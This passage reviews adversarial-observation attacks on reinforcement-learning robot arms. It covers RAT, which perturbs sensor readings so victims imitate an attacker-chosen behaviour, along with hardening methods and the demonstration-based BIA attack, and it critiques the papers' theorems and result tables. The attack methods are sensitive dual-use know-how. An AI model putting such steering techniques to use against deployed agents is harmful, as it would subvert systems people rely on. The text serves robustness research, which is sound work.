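The target policy $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$ learns to earn this reward through soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also pays a policy for keeping its actions varied. SAC trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and adjusts the policy to minimise

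$$J(\pi_{\text{tgt}})=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi_{\text{tgt}}}\big[\mu\log\pi_{\text{tgt}}(a|s)-Q(s,a)\big].$$

The first term penalises a policy that always picks the same few actions, the second favours actions with a high estimated value, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them. $\mathcal D$ is the replay buffer, a store of past steps. The reward model changes as labels come in, so RAT recomputes the stored rewards with the latest version of the model.

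### Making the victim imitate it

The attacker $\nu_\alpha$ is a network with weights $\alpha$. It reads the true state and outputs a vector $\Delta$ whose entries lie between −1 and 1, and the victim sees $\hat s=s+\epsilon\Delta$. This keeps every false state within the budget. The attacker trains to minimise

$$\mathcal L(\alpha;\omega)=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\Big[h_\omega(s)\,D_{KL}\big(\pi\circ\nu_\alpha(\cdot|s)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{tgt}}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

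The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the attacked victim and the target policy choose actions with the same probabilities. It is large when the attacked victim often takes actions that the target policy would almost never take. The factor $h_\omega(s)$ sets the weight of each state.

To reduce this loss by gradient descent, RAT has to compute how a small change in $\hat s$ would change the victim's action, which requires the victim's weights. The gradient at each stored state then gives the direction in which the attacker should push the observation. SA-RL must infer this direction from the rewards that follow its trials. After training, RAT's attacker needs only the true state.

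The loss compares actions one state at a time, so it doesn't account for where those actions lead. Suppose the target policy steers sharply left around an obstacle, and the attacker can trigger either a slight left turn, which ends in a collision, or a sharp right turn, which passes the obstacle on the other side. The slight left turn is closer to the target's action, so it has the lower loss.

An attacker that maximised the learned reward over the whole episode would choose the right turn. Yamabe and colleagues object that the RAT paper does not prove its lemma about such attackers. The missing proof matters little in practice because RAT trains its attacker on the imitation loss instead.

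RAT fills the buffer with data from both the attacked victim and the target policy. In each training episode, the attacked victim acts up to a randomly chosen step, and the target policy takes over from there. If the target policy collected all the data, the buffer would lack the states into which the attacked victim strays, and neither network would learn what to do there. The target policy, in turn, would have few examples of the behaviour it is supposed to learn if all the data came from the attacked victim. SAC can train on this mix because it can learn from steps that another policy took.

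### Choosing which states count

The weights $h_\omega(s)$ come from a third network, which trains in an outer loop around the attacker's training:

$$\min_\omega J(\alpha(\omega))\quad\text{subject to}\quad\alpha(\omega)=\arg\min_\alpha\mathcal L(\alpha;\omega).$$

The outer loss is the SAC loss again, now applied to the attacked victim instead of the target policy:

$$J(\alpha(\omega))=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi\circ\nu_{\alpha(\omega)}}\big[\mu\log\pi\circ\nu_{\alpha(\omega)}(a|s)-Q(s,a)\big].$$

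It is low when the attacked victim takes actions with a high $Q$ value for the attacker's goal. This takes some account of later consequences, since the turn that ends in a collision would have a low $Q$ value. But $Q$ is calculated as if the target policy will act from the next step on, and the victim may be unable to follow that policy.

Training the attacker to completion for every setting of $\omega$ would take far too long. RAT looks only one gradient step ahead, $\hat\alpha(\omega)=\alpha_t-\eta_t\nabla_\alpha\mathcal L(\alpha_t;\omega)$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size. The chain rule then gives

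$$\nabla_\omega J=-\eta_t\sum_s\Big[\nabla_{\hat\alpha}J^{\top}\,\nabla_\alpha D_{KL}(s)\Big]\nabla_\omega h_\omega(s),$$

with $D_{KL}(s)$ short for the divergence in state $s$. The bracket is positive if improving the imitation in state $s$ would also lower the outer loss, and in that case the update raises the weight of $s$. If the bracket is negative, the update lowers it.

The weights can direct the attacker's effort to certain states, but they don't determine which action it should trigger there. If the attacker could choose the false state for each true state separately, multiplying the divergence by a positive weight wouldn't change the best choice for any true state. The weights make a difference only because one network of limited size must learn to handle all the states in limited time. They therefore can't correct the choice at the obstacle.

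### What the convergence theorems cover

Bai and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. They assume that the outer loss is smooth, that the gradients are bounded, and that the step sizes follow a set schedule. After $T$ iterations of training, the first theorem gives

$$\min_{1\le t\le T}\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla_\omega J(\alpha_{t+1}(\omega_t))\|^2\big]\le O\big(1/\sqrt T\big).$$

So at some point in a long training run, small changes to the weighting network would hardly affect the outer loss. The second theorem states that the gradient of the attacker's own loss also goes to zero, so the attacker settles at a critical point.

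A critical point can be a poor solution. In the earlier example of the agent on a line, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 is already at a critical point when the agent stands at 0.9, because no false state it can show would change the agent's step. The theorems don't guarantee a minimum attack success rate or that RAT finds the strongest attacker.

The first theorem is also weaker than it looks. Its schedule caps the attacker's step size $\eta_t$ at $c_1/T$, for some constant $c_1$, and $\eta_t$ is a factor in the gradient $\nabla_\omega J$ above. A longer planned run (larger $T$) therefore shrinks this gradient even if the weights never improve. Bai and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the weighting function makes the attacker more effective, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

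### Results on robot arms

The main experiments use eight simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World: opening and closing a window, a drawer and a faucet, and locking and unlocking a door. Each victim is a SAC agent trained on one task for a million steps. The attack budget is 0.1.

In the manipulation scenario, the attacker wants the arm to grasp at a location far from the one its task requires, and succeeds if the relevant object ends up within 5 cm of the attacker's goal. In the opposite-behaviour scenario, the attacker wants the arm to undo its own task, for example by closing a window it has learned to open. This attack counts as successful if it meets Meta-World's own criteria.

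A scripted teacher, a program that always picks the better clip, supplied every label in these tests. SA-RL and PA-AD received as many labels as RAT and trained on reward models learned from those labels. Bai and colleagues also trained a version of each with the true reward for the attacker's task. The table gives average success rates in percent over 30 episodes, with standard deviations.

| Scenario | Task | RAT | SA-RL, true reward | SA-RL, labels | PA-AD, true reward | PA-AD, labels |
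|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Door Lock | 87 ± 10 | 76.5 ± 15 | 39.5 ± 30 | 4.5 ± 4 | 3.5 ± 7 |
| | Window Close | 72.5 ± 40 | 99 ± 3 | 23.5 ± 37 | 0 ± 0 | 0.5 ± 0 |
| | Drawer Close | 76 ± 25 | 57.5 ± 18 | 4 ± 8 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| | Faucet Close | 91 ± 7 | 66.5 ± 17 | 4.5 ± 9 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Opposite | Door Lock | 99 ± 3 | 8 ± 13 | 2 ± 0 | 9.5 ± 7 | 10 ± 9 |
| | Window Close | 99 ± 0 | 63 ± 35 | 20 ± 40 | 38.5 ± 24 | 55 ± 15 |
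| | Drawer Close | 92 ± 17 | 81 ± 21 | 63 ± 33 | 88.5 ± 8 | 79 ± 18 |
| | Faucet Close | 96 ± 13 | 7 ± 13 | 8 ± 16 | 19 ± 13 | 32 ± 11 |

Random noise succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, so the victims almost never did what the attacker wanted by accident. On every task, RAT beat both attackers that learned from the same labels. It beat SA-RL with the true reward by an average of 57 points in the opposite scenario, but only 7 in the manipulation scenario. On Door Unlock, which isn't in the table, RAT succeeded in 97% of episodes and SA-RL with the true reward in 11%.

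SA-RL with the true reward did better than RAT on Drawer Open and, in the manipulation scenario, on Window Close. RAT's standard deviation of 40 points on Window Close suggests that some runs produced attackers that nearly always succeeded, while others produced attackers that nearly always failed. An evaluator relying on a single bad run could easily have missed a weakness that SA-RL exploited in 99% of episodes.

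The reported spreads need some caution too. PA-AD trained on labels averages a 0.5% success rate on Window Close with a deviation of zero. Every run would then need a rate of exactly 0.5%, which 30 episodes can't produce.

Bai and colleagues attribute the weak results of SA-RL and PA-AD to a mismatch between the states the attacked victim visits and the states the desired behaviour passes through. RAT's access to the victim's weights can't fully explain the difference, because PA-AD has that access too. Poor tuning could also contribute. On Drawer Close and two other tasks, PA-AD's reported results were nearly the same with or without the true reward, and on Faucet Close in the opposite scenario the version with learned rewards did better. Yamabe and colleagues later obtained higher rates from PA-AD with the true reward, such as 82% for closing a window and 62% for unlocking a door, but they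 attacked different victims with a larger budget in different units.

RAT's budget may also be larger than it appears. The attacker adds its change directly to the state, and Meta-World gives positions in metres. Unless the victims rescale their readings first, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker shift each coordinate of a reported position by 10 cm, twice the distance that counts as success in the manipulation scenario. An arm that reaches for a handle at its reported position will then miss by 10 cm, even if its policy is good. Some of RAT's success may therefore come from false readings that would mislead any policy relying on them, rather than from a flaw in the victim's network. Training could reduce this weakness only by making the arm rely less on those readings.

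### Removing one part at a time

Bai and colleagues measured the contribution of each component by removing it on four tasks. The figures are average success rates over five runs.

| Scenario | Task | Full RAT | No weighting function | No mixed data | No target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Drawer Open | 99.1% | 91.3% | 68.0% | 21.7% |
| | Drawer Close | 80.9% | 70.2% | 26.0% | 8.0% |
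| Opposite | Faucet Open | 84.4% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| | Faucet Close | 95.1% | 94.1% | 59.1% | 13.0% |

The target policy contributes most to RAT's success. Without it, the success rate falls from 99.1% to 21.7% on Drawer Open, and the attack never succeeds on Faucet Open. On the two tasks that also appear in the main results, RAT without the target policy does about as well as SA-RL trained on labels, with success rates of 8% versus 4% on Drawer Close and 13% versus 8% on Faucet Close. Most of RAT's lead over SA-RL therefore seems to come from having a policy to imitate.

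Mixed data collection adds between 27 and 55 points, a large effect for a change that doesn't alter the attacker's network or its loss. This fits the idea that an attacker learns little from a good target policy if the two seldom visit the same states.

The evidence for the weighting function is much weaker. It adds 8 and 11 points on the drawer tasks and 1 on Faucet Close, but subtracts 5 on Faucet Open. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the ablation reports no standard deviations, and in the main results the standard deviation on Drawer Close was 25 points.

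Bai and colleagues also recorded 100 episodes with each of five attackers from successive stages of training, and found that the weighting network gave higher weights to the more successful episodes. The ablation does not clearly show whether this weighting makes the attacker stronger, so a tester with limited computing time could reasonably start without the network, which would also remove the outer loop.

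According to further results on the RAT project page, RAT became more successful with more labels, and all the attacks improved with a larger budget. On the two drawer and two faucet tasks, the learned reward rose and fell with the true one, so the reward model had learned more than the final outcome of each task.

### Demonstrations on Decision Transformers

Bai and colleagues also attacked Decision Transformers, which learn from recorded behaviour rather than by trial and error, as the robot-arm victims did. A Decision Transformer takes in recent states and actions and a target total reward, then predicts the next action much as a language model predicts the next word. The attacked models were publicly available, expert-level agents for two simulated robots, a running "cheetah" and a two-legged walker.

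Under attack, the cheetah ran backwards and did a push-up with its body at 90 degrees. The walker balanced on one foot, and in another demonstration appeared to dance with one leg raised. The paper shows these behaviours in sequences of still images, and the project page has captioned videos, including one of the cheetah lifting a leg.

These examples come without success rates, so they show that an attacker got each behaviour out of a Decision Transformer at least once, but not how often it could do so or whether random noise would sometimes have a similar effect. They do extend the range of behaviours well beyond what a reward-minimising attack is likely to find. SA-RL had already made a robot walk backwards, but an attacker trying to lower reward would be unlikely to arrive at a one-legged dance.

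Preference labels also make most sense for behaviours like a dance, which a person can recognise more easily than write a reward function for. The robot-arm tasks, for which success rates were reported, each already had a reward function that a tester could have given to SA-RL. The case for RAT over SA-RL is therefore strongest for behaviours like the dance, which Bai and colleagues demonstrated but didn't measure.

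### RAT as a test of robustness

Two arms under attack may earn the same low reward even though one waves about beside a door and the other locks it as the attacker intended. RAT's success rate distinguishes these cases. The experiments don't measure the more troubling case, in which an attacker steers the victim while the victim's reward stays high. An arm that locks a door it was supposed to unlock has failed at its own task, so an ordinary reward test would at least show that something was wrong.

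RAT needs white-box access, so a developer who finds that it succeeds 99% of the time has found a real weakness but hasn't learned how hard that weakness would be to exploit without the weights. Yamabe and colleagues also object that RAT runs three separate optimisations and usually needs thousands of labels. In the experiments, the labels took no human effort and were always correct, whereas people would take many hours to supply them and would make mistakes. The robot-arm results don't measure how much either problem would weaken the attack.

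RAT makes a failed attack easier to interpret, because a tester can first let the target policy control the robot directly. If the policy can't perform the behaviour, the labels or the training were inadequate, and the failed attack is not evidence that the victim is robust. If it can, the tester can look for states where the attacked victim still diverges widely from the target policy. A longer search for false states there may show whether the attacker missed a way to trigger the right action. SA-RL doesn't allow this check because it has no separate policy that performs the behaviour.

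A harder limitation is that the tester has to think of the behaviour in advance. Each behaviour needs its own labels, target policy and attacker, and success rates can vary widely between behaviours. PA-AD with the true reward almost never got the arm to grasp at a wrong location, but it succeeded in 88.5% of episodes on Drawer Close in the opposite scenario. A tester who tried it only on wrong locations would have seen almost no successful attacks.

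## Training robot arms against the RAT attack

Bai and colleagues also used RAT to harden agents. They built it into ATLA and WocaR, two methods designed against reward-minimising attacks, to make RAT-ATLA and RAT-WocaR. They then attacked the hardened arms with RAT, PA-AD and SA-RL, so the results also give some evidence about whether the hardening transfers to attacks other than RAT. They conclude that both methods "substantially improve agent robustness". The published figures support this better for RAT-WocaR than for RAT-ATLA, and they don't show whether the hardened arms can still do their own tasks.

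### RAT-ATLA: a RAT attacker in the alternating loop

ATLA alternates between training an agent and training an attacker that earns $-r$. RAT-ATLA keeps the alternation and puts a RAT attacker in the second role:

1. The attacker stays fixed. The agent acts on altered observations and learns from the reward on its own task.
2. The agent stays fixed. The attacker learns to make this version of the agent imitate the target policy.

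The second half now involves a reward model, a target policy and a weighting function as well as an attacker. This need not multiply the number of preference labels, because the labels describe the behaviour the attacker wants, which stays the same when the agent changes. The reward model and the target policy can therefore, in principle, carry over from one round to the next. In the training commands that Bai and colleagues published with their code, RAT-ATLA on Door Lock has a limit of 9,000 labels, the same as a RAT attacker alone in the manipulation scenario.

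Changing the attacker also changes what the agent learns to resist. In ATLA, whatever the attacker gains the agent loses, so an agent that protects its reward is also frustrating the attacker. In RAT-ATLA the two sides pursue different things:

$$\text{agent: }\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\pi\circ\nu}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad \text{attacker: }\min_\nu\;\mathcal D(\pi\circ\nu,\pi_{\text{tgt}}).$$

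Alternating training teaches the agent to resist steering only where the steering lowers its reward. In the earlier example of the agent on a line, an attacker could hold the agent near 0.6 while it still earned full reward. Alternating training would not fix that weakness, because moving the threshold would not increase the agent's reward. The problem is smaller for the robot arms, because an arm loses reward when it grasps in the wrong place or closes the faucet it should open.

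### RAT-WocaR: no attacker to train

WocaR estimates the lowest reward an agent could get under attack and trains the agent to raise that estimate. RAT-WocaR instead estimates the reward of the target policy and trains the agent to lower it. Neither method uses extra episodes to train an attacker.

The main text of the paper gives no equations for this, but WocaR's own rule suggests what they could look like. Replace the victim's reward with the learned reward $\hat r_\psi$ for the attacker's behaviour, and replace the minimum with a maximum:

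$$\overline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\hat r_\psi(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\overline Q(s',a')\Big].$$

As before, $\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that an attacker could trigger in state $s'$. The value $\overline Q(s,a)$ is the most the attacker could earn after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, by always triggering the available action that suits the attacker best. An extra loss term would steer the agent away from actions with a high $\overline Q$.

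A penalty of this kind has an advantage over RAT-ATLA: it trains the agent to resist the attacker even when the attack doesn't affect the agent's own reward. In the line example, it would push the threshold away from 0.5 to keep the agent from reaching 0.6. But the designers still have to specify in advance which behaviour to penalise, and a wrong guess may help the real attacker, as it did in the line example.

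Adapting WocaR is also practical because its worst-case network can learn from old steps, which SAC, the algorithm Bai and colleagues use for their arms, already stores in a replay buffer. Liang and colleagues had built versions only for PPO and for DQN, an algorithm for choosing among a list of actions, but they expected extending WocaR to other algorithms to be easy.

### Four hardened arms under three attacks

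The test covers four Meta-World tasks: locking and unlocking a door, and opening and closing a faucet. Each task has four hardened agents, two trained with the new methods and two with ATLA and PA-ATLA. Each figure below is the average reward over 100 episodes, with its standard deviation.

The last two columns are recalculated from the first three. Brackets show the average Bai and colleagues printed where it differs from the recalculated one by more than rounding would explain.

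| Task | Hardening | RAT | PA-AD | SA-RL | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | RAT-ATLA | 874 ± 444 | 628 ± 486 | 503 ± 120 | 668 | 503 |
| | RAT-WocaR | 774 ± 241 | 527 ± 512 | 520 ± 236 | 607 | 520 |
| | PA-ATLA | 491 ± 133 | 483 ± 15 | 517 ± 129 | 497 | 483 |
| | ATLA | 469 ± 11 | 629 ± 455 | 583 ± 173 | 560 (545) | 469 |
| Door Unlock | RAT-ATLA | 477 ± 203 | 745 ± 75 | 623 ± 60 | 615 | 477 |
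| | RAT-WocaR | 525 ± 78 | 647 ± 502 | 506 ± 39 | 559 | 506 |
| | PA-ATLA | 398 ± 12 | 381 ± 11 | 398 ± 79 | 392 (389) | 381 |
| | ATLA | 393 ± 36 | 377 ± 8 | 385 ± 26 | 385 | 377 |
| Faucet Open | RAT-ATLA | 442 ± 167 | 451 ± 96 | 504 ± 55 | 466 | 442 |
| | RAT-WocaR | 1,223 ± 102 | 1,824 ± 413 | 1,575 ± 389 | 1,541 | 1,223 |
| | PA-ATLA | 438 ± 53 | 588 ± 222 | 373 ± 32 | 466 | 373 |
| | ATLA | 610 ± 293 | 523 ± 137 | 495 ± 305 | 543 (522) | 495 |
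| Faucet Close | RAT-ATLA | 1,048 ± 343 | 1,223 ± 348 | 570 ± 453 | 947 | 570 |
| | RAT-WocaR | 1,369 ± 158 | 1,416 ± 208 | 3,372 ± 1,311 | 2,052 | 1,369 |
| | PA-ATLA | 661 ± 279 | 371 ± 65 | 704 ± 239 | 579 (538) | 371 |
| | ATLA | 1,362 ± 149 | 688 ± 196 | 426 ± 120 | 825 | 426 |

All four wrong averages belong to the older methods, and all are too low, by 3 to 41 points. Correcting them doesn't change the order of the agents on any task. The mismatches are still a little worrying, because the mistake might be in an individual figure rather than the average. If PA-ATLA's printed average of 538 on Faucet Close is right, its three individual figures must be about 120 points too high in total. The preprint and the published version have the same mismatches.

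The caption labels the figures only as "average return" and does not specify the task. The conclusions make sense only if this is the reward on the agent's own task, where higher is better. If it were the attack reward, RAT-WocaR would have produced the least robust agents in the table on both faucet tasks.

According to the general description of the experiments, the PA-AD and SA-RL attackers learn from the same kind of preference labels as RAT. If that is also true here, all three attackers are trained to produce the same behaviour and differ only in how they search for false states. The table would then test whether training against RAT protects against other attack methods, but not whether it protects against attacks that target a different behaviour.

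### What transferred on Door Lock

On Door Lock, the hardening seems to work against only one attack. Under RAT, the arm trained with RAT-ATLA earns a reward of 874, compared with 469 for the arm trained with ATLA. Under PA-AD the two are almost equal, at 628 and 629, and under SA-RL the RAT-ATLA arm does worse, with 503 against 583. Someone who tested only with RAT would report that the new training had nearly doubled the arm's reward under attack.

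ATLA trains against the SA-RL attack, so each agent arguably does better against the attack it was trained against. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already reported a stronger version of this pattern, in which agents retrained against a specific attacker were robust only to that attacker and did poorly even under random noise, a weaker attack.

But the other three tasks don't repeat the pattern. The next table gives RAT-ATLA's reward minus ATLA's.

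| Task | Under RAT | Under PA-AD | Under SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | +405 | −1 | −80 |
| Door Unlock | +84 | +368 | +238 |
| Faucet Open | −168 | −72 | +9 |
| Faucet Close | −314 | +535 | +144 |
| Average | +2 | +208 | +78 |

On Faucet Close, RAT-ATLA does worse than ATLA under RAT, the attack it trained against, but better under PA-AD and SA-RL. Averaged over the four tasks, it has no advantage over ATLA under RAT and keeps one only under the other two attacks. This is not enough to conclude that the training transfers unusually well. If training against RAT had taught the arms something general about resisting false observations, we would expect at least some of the benefit to appear under RAT too.

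The differences may instead reflect how individual training runs turned out. Each figure averages 100 episodes, so its standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. On Door Lock, the standard error is about 45 for the gain of 405 and about 21 for the loss of 80, so both are probably real differences between these particular arms. The tie under PA-AD is much less certain, since a gap of 130 points in either direction would fit the data. These standard errors don't measure how much another arm trained by the same method would differ. That difference can be large, as it was between the two groups' ATLA Walkers under PA-AD.

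### The average attack and the worst one

Bai and colleagues rank the agents by their average reward over the three attacks. RAT-ATLA comes first on both door tasks, and RAT-WocaR comes first on both faucet tasks. If the agents are ranked by their lowest reward instead, RAT-WocaR comes first on all four tasks.

The lowest reward is the better measure when an attacker can choose the attack. Write $J_i$ for the agent's reward under attack $i$, and $J^*$ for its reward under the most damaging attacker that the budget allows. Then

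$$J^*\;\le\;\min_i J_i\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J_i.$$

Both scores are upper limits on the arm's reward under the worst possible attack, but the minimum is the tighter one. Adding an attack can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, whereas adding a weak attack raises the average even though the arm is no more robust. If Bai and colleagues had tried a fourth attack under which ATLA's Door Lock arm earned 1,500, the arm's average would have risen from 560 to 795. An average is appropriate for disturbances that nobody chooses, such as sensor faults, provided that the tester weights each one by how often it occurs.

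SA-RL seems to have been a weak attack on Faucet Close. The RAT-WocaR arm earned a reward of 3,372 under it, more than twice its reward under either of the other attacks. That may reflect the weakness of the attack as much as the robustness of the arm. When SA-RL learned from labels, it succeeded in fewer than one episode in ten against ordinary Faucet Close arms. Without the SA-RL result, RAT-WocaR's average reward falls from 2,052 to 1,393, close to its lowest reward of 1,369.

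Averaging over attacks can hide real differences between agents as well as inflate them. Liang and colleagues compared WocaR with plain smoothing on the Atari game BankHeist. Under two simple attacks that compute each altered frame separately, the agents earned similar rewards. WocaR earned 1,214 and the smoothed agent 1,176 under one, and they earned 1,045 and 1,024 under the other. Under PA-AD, WocaR earned 754 and the smoothed agent 489. WocaR's average reward over the three attacks is 12% higher than the smoothed agent's, while its lowest reward is 54% higher.

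Scoring the robot-arm agents by their lowest reward favours RAT-WocaR more than RAT-ATLA. RAT-WocaR leads the runner-up by only 17 points on Door Lock and 29 on Door Unlock, but by 728 on Faucet Open and 799 on Faucet Close. RAT-ATLA's lead over ATLA on Door Lock shrinks from 108 points to 34, and on Faucet Open RAT-ATLA trails ATLA by 53.

The case for RAT-WocaR doesn't depend much on the choice of score. It beats PA-ATLA in all 12 comparisons and ATLA in 10 of 12, losing only on Door Lock under PA-AD and SA-RL. RAT-ATLA beats ATLA in 7 of 12, which is little better than chance.

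### Is RAT the strongest attack on hardened arms?

Bai and colleagues also conclude from the table that RAT can carry out stronger attacks on robust agents. If the strongest attack is the one that leaves an agent with the least reward, RAT is strongest in 5 of the 16 rows, SA-RL in 7 and PA-AD in 4. Three equally strong attacks would each be strongest in about five rows by chance. In four rows the strongest attack leads by fewer than ten points, but even if RAT had won every one of those that it could have, it would be strongest in only six rows.

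The average over all 16 agents is 722 under RAT, 719 under PA-AD and 753 under SA-RL. SA-RL appears weakest because of one agent, whose figure under that attack is 3,372. Excluding this agent from all three averages lowers SA-RL's to 579 and RAT's only to 679.

RAT does especially poorly against arms that were not trained to resist it, which is where the claim would matter most. Among the eight ATLA and PA-ATLA agents, it is the strongest attack only once, against ATLA on Door Lock. On the other three tasks, it is the weakest of the three attacks against the ATLA arm. On Faucet Close, that arm earns a reward of 1,362 under RAT and 426 under SA-RL, so a tester relying on RAT would have overestimated the arm's reward under the stronger attack by a factor of about three.

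On a more charitable reading, Bai and colleagues claim only that RAT is "capable of executing stronger attacks", and one good example is enough to support that. The ATLA arm on Door Lock is such an example. RAT brings it down to 469, whereas a tester without RAT would have brought it down only to 583, using the next best attack.

More importantly, RAT is designed to make the arm do something in particular, not to lower its reward. An arm that does exactly what the attacker wants may earn more reward on its own task than one that flails. RAT could therefore be the best of the three at imposing behaviour on hardened arms and still look mediocre here. We can't tell from the table, which contains no attack success rates. Bai and colleagues motivate their approach by arguing that reward is too generic a measure of safety, so it is odd that they judge the hardening by reward alone. Their code already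 records the attack success rate during training, according to its documentation.

### Could the hardened arms still do their tasks?

A reward of 874 is hard to interpret without knowing what an arm earns for locking the door. For the same four tasks, Yamabe and colleagues report what an agent fully trained on each task earns, and what an agent trained on the opposite task earns on it when random noise disturbs its observations. An arm trained to unlock doors, for example, collects 589 points on the reward function for locking them, presumably because it moves near the lock.

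| Task | Agent trained on the task | Agent trained on the opposite task, under noise | ATLA and PA-ATLA | RAT-ATLA | RAT-WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 3,845 | 589 | 469–629 | 503–874 | 520–774 |
| Door Unlock | 4,690 | 391 | 377–398 | 477–745 | 506–647 |
| Faucet Open | 4,544 | 1,372 | 373–610 | 442–504 | 1,223–1,824 |
| Faucet Close | 4,754 | 897 | 371–1,362 | 570–1,223 | 1,369–3,372 |

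The last three columns give the range of each method's rewards under the three attacks. Of the 48 rewards of hardened arms, 27 are lower than the reward that an arm trained to do the reverse task earns by accident. The gain of 405 on Door Lock raises the arm's reward from slightly below that accidental level to about 9% of the way from that level to a fully trained agent's reward. Even on Faucet Open, where RAT-WocaR does best relative to the older methods, its rewards range from below the accidental level to above it. Only the reward of 3,372 on Faucet Close is high enough to suggest that the arm usually finished its task.

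The comparison is rough because the two groups trained different agents and because it assumes that they used the same reward functions and equally long episodes. If Bai and colleagues' episodes were half as long, for instance, their figures would all look about half as good as they should. But such a difference would have to be very large for most of these rewards to count as successes.

Average rewards also don't show how often an arm succeeded. On Door Lock under PA-AD, RAT-ATLA has an average reward of 628 with a standard deviation of 486. An arm that earned 480 in 92 episodes and 2,300 in another eight would have almost the same mean and standard deviation, and it might be locking the door late in one episode out of twelve. An arm that often gets close to the lock but never turns it could also produce these figures. A success rate would distinguish these two kinds of robustness. *ARB4WM*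 (2026), a benchmark that attacks agents working from camera images, measures Meta-World performance by task success rate, and Yamabe and colleagues report attack success rates alongside attack rewards.

An arm may earn low reward under attack because the attack defeats a competent arm, or because hardening has left the arm unable to do the task at all. Bai and colleagues don't report the clean rewards that would distinguish these cases. On Door Unlock, the ATLA arm earns 393, 377 and 385 under three quite different attacks, with little variation between episodes. One would expect this from an arm that has learned nothing useful, though three completely successful attacks could also produce it. It is plausible that hardening damaged the arm, since an early attempt at adversarial training ruined Hopper's clean reward.

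A hardened arm can still perform its task well. Yamabe and colleagues used SA-PPO to harden arms on the same tasks, and these arms had clean rewards of 4,380 on Faucet Open and 4,304 on Faucet Close. On the door tasks, however, clean reward was only 2,299 for locking and 2,017 for unlocking, so hardening can greatly reduce clean reward even when the method trains without an attacker. Liang and colleagues examined this trade-off by plotting each method's clean reward against its worst reward under attack.

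### Where the gains might come from

The table has no ordinary arm either, so it doesn't show how much robustness any of the four methods added. RAT's earlier results on ordinary arms can't serve as a baseline, because they are success rates and the results for hardened arms are rewards. For example, RAT-ATLA might have cut RAT's 99% success rate on Door Lock to 10%, or hardly changed it.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement over the older methods is due to RAT. Bai and colleagues describe their hardened arms as SAC agents but label one of the older methods ATLA-PPO. If that label is accurate, the comparison changes both the learning algorithm and the opponent. An arm that learned its task better could then earn more reward under attack without being any harder to steer. Running both attackers in the same loop with the same algorithm would rule this out.

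RAT-WocaR's strong results raise the same difficulty. The table omits plain WocaR, although it had outperformed PA-ATLA under PA-AD on walking robots. Liang and colleagues found in ablations that WocaR's smoothing and state weights each made agents more robust. If RAT-WocaR kept them, its lead on the faucet tasks could come largely from WocaR, and an arm hardened without regard to a chosen behaviour might have done just as well.

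## Existing defences tested against attackers that imitate a chosen behaviour

Bai and colleagues judged their hardened arms by the reward each arm earned on its own task. Yamabe and colleagues instead measured how much of the attacker's task an attacked arm carried out, for ordinary arms and for arms hardened by six methods. Training against a reward-minimising attacker protected the arms only a little. Policy smoothing protected them much better, though some smoothed arms could barely do their own task any more.

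### Imitation without the victim's weights

Their attack, the Behaviour Imitation Attack (BIA), starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of a target policy doing what the attacker wants. It needs neither the victim's weights nor a reward function for the behaviour. Training repeats three steps:

1. The attacker's network reads the true state and outputs a false one within the budget. The victim acts on it, and the program records the true state and the action.
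2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these records from the demonstrations. Its output $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the attacked victim.
3. The attacker earns $-\log D(s,a)$ at every step and improves by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Together the two networks solve

$$\min_\nu\max_D\;\mathbb E_{\pi\circ\nu}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{tgt}}}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

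The attacker's reward for a step is 0.11 if the discriminator assigns a 90% probability to the step coming from the attacked victim, 0.69 if it considers the victim and a demonstration equally likely, and 2.3 if it assigns a 90% probability to a demonstration. This is a standard way to train a robot from demonstrations, except that the network being trained picks false observations instead of actions.

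RAT's attacker compares actions one state at a time. BIA's attacker maximises the sum of its future rewards, so it can accept a poor match now for a better one later, as with the sharp right turn in the earlier obstacle example.

In the main experiments, the attacker had 20 demonstration episodes. It did almost as well with four but not with one, probably because a single episode covers only one starting position. A second version of BIA, whose discriminator receives pairs of successive states and no actions, did nearly as well as the first, since in these tasks the action can largely be inferred from the change of state.

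### Attacks on ordinary arms

The tests use ten Meta-World tasks in five opposing pairs, such as opening and closing a window. The victim has learned one task of a pair with PPO, and the attacker tries to make it do the other. The attacker's budget is 0.3, so it can shift each reading by up to 0.3 of that reading's standard deviation. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes.

Yamabe and colleagues compared six attacks: the two versions of BIA, random noise, SA-RL and PA-AD (both with the true reward for the attacker's task), and targeted PGD. Targeted PGD (projected gradient descent) uses the victim's weights to search, separately at each step, for the false state that brings the victim's action closest to the target policy's. The table gives the attack reward, which is what the attacked arm earns on the attacker's task. The BIA columns are for the version that sees actions.

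| Attacker's task | Target policy | Random noise | Targeted PGD | PA-AD | SA-RL | BIA | BIA success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window-close | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 4,255 | 4,505 | 3,962 | 72% |
| Window-open | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 493 | 506 | 566 | 12% |
| Drawer-close | 4,868 | 1,069 | 2,891 | 3,768 | 4,658 | 4,760 | 100% |
| Drawer-open | 4,713 | 841 | 953 | 1,607 | 1,499 | 1,556 | 0% |
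| Faucet-close | 4,754 | 897 | 1,092 | 1,241 | 3,409 | 3,316 | 68% |
| Faucet-open | 4,544 | 1,372 | 2,541 | 1,420 | 1,448 | 3,031 | 12% |
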